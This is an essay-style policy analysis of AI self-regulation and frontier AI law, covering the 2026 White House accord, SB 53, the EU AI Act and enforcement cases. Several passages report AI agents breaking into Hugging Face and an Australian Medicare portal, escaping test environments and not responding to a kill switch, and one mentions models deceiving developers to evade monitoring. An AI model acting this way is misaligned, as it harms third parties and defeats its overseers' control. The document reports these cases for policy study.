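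Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was 52%. Scores were lowest for protecting model files, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

Some companies with a zero may have protected their files well but withheld the details to avoid helping thieves. As with New York's hiring software, an observer could not tell whether a company had broken its promise or kept it without disclosing the evidence. But companies could have published an outside auditor's conclusion without revealing the details of their security.

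In 2023, Anthropic made a more demanding promise, to pause the development of more dangerous models if its safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge. Under its new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

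This is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019, and Anthropic may be right about what a lone pause would achieve. The change still shows a weakness of self-regulation. The freedom to revise rules quickly is useful when a rule is out of date, but it also lets a company remove a rule because obeying it has become burdensome.

Companies sometimes hold back products without a legal order. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Its AI agents had already attacked another company, Hugging Face, and lawmakers and the press were watching closely, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have made the same decision without these pressures.

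### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Some writers use the first half of the title and some the second, but both refer to the same agreement. Londono (2026), in the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, uses the second half. He calls the agreement in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

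The signatories agreed on four layers of oversight. A company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the accord's wording on hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached systems outside their test environments.

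The signatories' reasons resemble the general case for self-regulation. Trump said that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said innovation and safety did not conflict. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for binding rules earlier that month, said the companies needed to work together to "win safely". Duball reports these remarks in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments.

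Critics replied that the companies had promised very little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with the agreements that American officials negotiate when a foreign investment threatens national security. The law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies say they "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. According to the article, the word "will" appears only in their promise to meet regularly and set standards.

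That reading is a little too harsh. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies also say they are "committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. But the commitment has no deadline, and no definition precise enough for anyone to show that the companies had broken it.

The accord leaves out most of the details that would make its audits useful. It sets no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), and companies need not publish the results (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*). Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could hire a friendly auditor for a narrow review, keep the report private and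 truthfully say that it had followed the accord.

The blog post *Incumbent Advantage* objects instead that the signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so the accord adds no burden. But the companies wrote that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. If Congress did so, smaller developers would have to build from scratch what the six already have. This is Stigler's theory applied to AI. However, a law with a high computing threshold, like the proposed FRONTIER Act, would spare small developers. The more immediate risk is that lawmakers treat the accord as a reason not to legislate.

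### What made INPO different

Bhopal gave chemical companies a shared reputation to protect, just as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators. A shared reputation therefore cannot explain why INPO appears to have worked better than the chemical industry's self-regulation. The table lists the conditions that differed and compares them with the two White House agreements.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | White House commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 |
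|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm belongs | Yes | No, about a tenth of firms and a third of plants | No | No |
| Someone outside the firm checks its practice | Yes, including staff from other operators | No | Only in part, through outside testing of models | Promised, but the firm can choose the auditor |
| Firms learn how they compare | Yes, through ratings | Not reliably, since firms assessed themselves | No | No |
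| A poor result costs the firm money | Yes, through insurance | No | No | No |
| A regulator can act on serious failures | Yes, by closing the plant | Only if the firm also broke the law | Only if the firm also broke the law | Only if the firm also broke the law |
| Members compete little | Yes, for INPO's first two decades | No | No | No |

The AI industry's small size is an advantage that the table leaves out. A dozen frontier developers can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical firms could, and the largest have much to lose if an accident turns the public against AI. But only six companies signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined in 2023, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. An accident at one of these non-signers could damage the rest of the industry.

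Of the conditions in the table, the accord comes closest to meeting the one on outside checks. It would fully meet that condition if an independent body assigned the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. The same body could give every board a comparison of all six companies, as INPO does for the chief executives of its member utilities. Insurers could then charge more for cover after a bad report. The companies could arrange most of this without waiting for Congress, although they would need advice on antitrust law.

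A regulator is harder to replace. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic a day after the accord. But a company that promises only "robust" controls has said little that could prove false. State and European laws also provide some backing, though American officials have no power comparable to the NRC's authority to close a reactor.

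The last condition in the table may be the hardest for AI companies to meet. In the 1980s most American power companies had local monopolies, so an operator could show its mistakes to another without losing customers. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn secrets worth billions of dollars. Independent reviewers can deal with that problem, but a developer that postpones a model after a bad review will still lose customers to rivals that never joined the scheme.

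## Frontier AI laws and their enforcement

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that bind frontier developers whether or not they signed the White House accord. By December 2026, California's law had been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission had been able to enforce the EU's rules for four months.

### What binds developers now

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Start date | Who checks | Who enforces |
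|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; no compulsory audit | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same developers | Nearly the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
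| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same developers | Nearly the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Independent auditors | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Document the model and respect copyright; with systemic risk, also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | AI Office | European Commission |

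The state laws are similar because the later ones drew on the earlier ones. New York's governor amended her state's bill to bring it closer to California's (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). Illinois then built on both and added the audit, which no other American jurisdiction required when Illinois's governor signed the law (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

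California's SB 53 requires every developer above the computing threshold to report incidents, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model, conceal an incident and owe no penalty under the law.

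Large developers must also send the state a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This duty is valuable because a model can do damage before its release.

The EU supplements its AI Act with a code of practice, published in July 2025, that turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it meets the Act. A signatory whose model poses systemic risk must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and must give the AI Office its safety framework and a report on the model. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. California relies more on publication, so journalists and researchers can read more of what companies report, but officials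 get less confidential detail.

### Proposals that are not yet law

Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would impose safety duties on frontier developers. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, they would have to:

- secure their models
- manage serious risks
- accept independent evaluation
- tell the government rapidly about significant incidents
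- publish safety frameworks
- update their practices as standards change

A new regulator would enforce these duties. The government expects to legislate in early 2027, but has not settled the penalties or exactly which developers the law would cover. It has also raised the idea of a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm.

The FRONTIER Act in the US House would require outside audits. The Senate bill by Schatz and Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Mills reported in October that the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on that bill. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes other bipartisan proposals for pre-release tests and ways to shut down dangerous systems. None of these proposals had become law by late November.

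California may act sooner. On 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state set minimum safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

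CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to developers, as in the Gujarat experiment. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### The enforcement record

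According to Mills, the European Commission sent its first information requests on 1 September 2026, a month after its new enforcement powers took effect. The requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. They reached beyond the dozen or so frontier developers because the Act also covers less powerful general-purpose models. A request is not an accusation, but the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer. No fine has been reported so far, and outsiders have not seen the replies.

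California's biggest case does not appear to rest on its AI law, SB 53. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He had subpoenaed OpenAI about six weeks earlier (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The suit alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. News reports of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53.

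Bonta called the attack "one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

SB 53 is probably a poor fit for this case. It penalizes developers that fail to publish or report required information, make false statements or violate their own frameworks, but it sets no standard for containing a model during tests. A developer could therefore test a dangerous model carelessly without violating SB 53, unless its own framework required more care.

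The older laws also offer stronger remedies. California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged conduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That could cost far more than $1 million. But a court must decide after the event what a careful developer would have done, which may take years.

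The dispute also shows a drawback of California having no inspectorate. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI had not answered the office's detailed questions about other attacks. An inspector with a legal right to the company's records could have looked for the answers before anyone filed a lawsuit.

States without a frontier AI law have acted too. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop the company from continuing work on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, OpenAI would face a tougher condition than any in SB 53.

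The number of incidents developers have reported to California is not public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce summaries that anonymise and combine the information. These could show how often developers report incidents, but may not show whether a particular company reported a particular incident.

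### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, one to three months after the intrusion, and told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after finding out.

*California SB 53* (2025) was in force when the Medicare intrusion happened but probably did not require anyone to report it. The law limits critical safety incidents to four kinds. Two involve death or injury caused by someone gaining access to a model's files or by a developer losing control of the model. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing known about the intrusion comes close to those thresholds.

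The remaining kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits this kind when it describes the law's high bar for reporting. The agent's behavior could qualify if it hid its activity from OpenAI, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

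The EU's rules are harder to apply. Under the Act, serious incidents include serious harm to health or property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. But an intrusion in Australia with no known damage may not count as serious, and the duty to report may depend on whether the model was on the European market.

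The table shows when a report would have been due under each rule if the rule covered the intrusion and OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on 31 August, the date most favourable to the company.

| Rule | In force in August 2026? | Did it cover the intrusion? | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably not | 15 September |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Probably not | 3 September |
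| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories | Unclear | 5 September |
| California's recommended changes | No, not yet law | Probably | 2 September |
| Australia's plan | No, not yet law | Probably | No deadline set |

A report on 10 September would have met only one of the deadlines in the table, California's existing one. It would have missed that too if OpenAI had found out before 26 August. Illinois's law uses nearly the same definitions as California's and New York's, so it probably would not have covered the intrusion either.

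None of these state or European rules required OpenAI to tell Australia. Under California's law, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text on CounselStack allows officials to pass the reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. Australia's data breach law requires the organisation that holds the personal information to give notice. If the portal held personal information, that duty would have fallen on the victim, which might not have known about the intrusion.

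A shorter deadline would remove only part of the delay. Under a 48-hour deadline, Australia would have learned of the intrusion 8 to 38 days sooner. If OpenAI had noticed the intrusion within a day, Australia could have learned of it at least a month sooner, even if the company had taken just as long to report it. Reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly has fewer incidents to report and can report them later.

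In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A monitoring duty would also need to cover released agents, which can break into other systems too.

### Trust but verify

The most developed defence of SB 53 is that it helps governments learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that legislators risk entrenching a bad rule if they act too soon and allowing harm if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Officials check those claims and use what they learn to inform later laws.

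The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is often sceptical of regulation but starts from a similar position. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and he argues that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

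Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have stopped a company from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February.

SB 53 also relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. It gives officials no general right to inspect a model and requires no outside audit. Illinois will supply some of that verification when its audits begin in 2028. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs better ways to evaluate and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Medicare intrusion supports them on both points. It was one of the clearest warnings in the law's first year, and SB 53 probably did not require anyone to report it, although the law was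 meant to produce evidence about AI risks.

Critics who call SB 53 too weak can point to how it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. The criticism is harder to dismiss now that OpenAI has asked for amendments to strengthen the law, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says the company had opposed. Engadget dates that opposition to 2024, but the bill before the legislature that year was SB 1047.

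Others think tougher rules are premature. The CCIA argued that compulsory audits in New York would create inflexible costs without making AI safer. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 argued that computing thresholds may miss smaller models that gain dangerous abilities through more efficient training. These are good reasons to be careful about detailed technical standards, since the double-hull rule discouraged better tanker designs. They are weaker reasons to avoid incident reporting, which costs little, needs no agreed measure of safety, and would help officials collect evidence they may lack.

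The complaint that state laws create a patchwork is also weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general. Mills counts 131 state AI laws passed in 2024, up from 49 the year before, but most concern specific uses such as deepfakes and hiring. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three frontier laws nearly identical. It reports that OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states build what could become a national standard. A developer could meet all three laws' reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one.

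Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a future federal reporting rule instead of California's, if the federal rule is at least equivalent. The laws could still diverge, particularly if California adopts its new recommendations and the others do not. For now, the more serious fragmentation is between governments, since California has no duty to pass on a report it receives about an attack on another country.

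### How far the older cases transfer

Regulators can more easily inspect every frontier developer because there are only a dozen or so, and they can more easily collect large fines because several are very rich. But rich companies have political influence, and governments may depend on them. The L.A. Times reports that AI companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California therefore has a financial interest in the industry's growth, as the offshore oil regulator did. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but legislators may find it harder to approve a rule that could drive AI companies away.

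The small number of developers also makes it hard to tell whether a law works. The federal trial of inspections covered thousands of workplaces and still could not quite rule out chance. A trial with twelve developers could detect only a very large effect. Regulators could instead choose at random which safety tests an outside body repeats. That would show whether developers and auditors report honestly, but not whether the law prevents disasters.

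Rapid change makes rules that depend on a fixed technical limit less effective. Britain's compulsory load line tables lasted sixteen years before the Board of Trade revised them, and a computing threshold is unlikely to stay useful for nearly as long. But developers also replace their leading models far more often than people replace houses or railway cars, so a rule that applied only to new models would soon cover most of the ones people use. Building in a precaution from the start may also be cheaper than adding it later, as it was for the cotton mills that bought new machines.

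The greatest obstacle is probably the lack of an agreed measure of safety. Reed's committee could calculate a safe freeboard because surveyors had collected data on many ships and the physics of floating was well understood. Officials have no comparable data or theory for AI models, so they cannot yet write the equivalent of the 1890 tables.

Inspectors can check compliance with some useful duties without an overall measure. They can check whether a company keeps records of what its agents do, or ask it to shut down a running model, as California's recommendations suggest. The shutdown test would need to be demanding, because a demonstration with a model that shuts down readily might prove little. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond when staff activated a "kill switch".

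Laws are harder to enforce when a service is supplied across borders, although port state control suggests part of a solution. A country can set conditions for companies that want to sell there, as the EU's Act does, just as a port can detain a ship. But a ship has to enter a port before it can do damage there, while an AI agent being tested in California can break into a foreign computer over the internet. This can happen even if the developer hasn't released the model and sells nothing in the victim's country. Australia can punish OpenAI because the company does business there, but it would have much less power over a developer that did not.

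European ports also share what their inspectors find, and this practice may transfer better to AI. Governments could agree to warn one another when an AI agent attacks a system in another country, without first agreeing on how safe a model should be.

Frontier AI has a short accident history, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety, as it is for nuclear reactors. Less serious intrusions are now common enough to count, but a rise in reports may not mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. Suppose a new law cuts intrusions from 100 to 80 a year, while better monitoring raises the share that developers discover and report from 20% to 50%. Reports would double, from 20 to 40, even though the law was working. Regulators would do better to also record how each incident was discovered and how long it went unnoticed. If developers find most intrusions within hours, before any victim complains,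 their monitoring has probably improved, even if total reports have risen.
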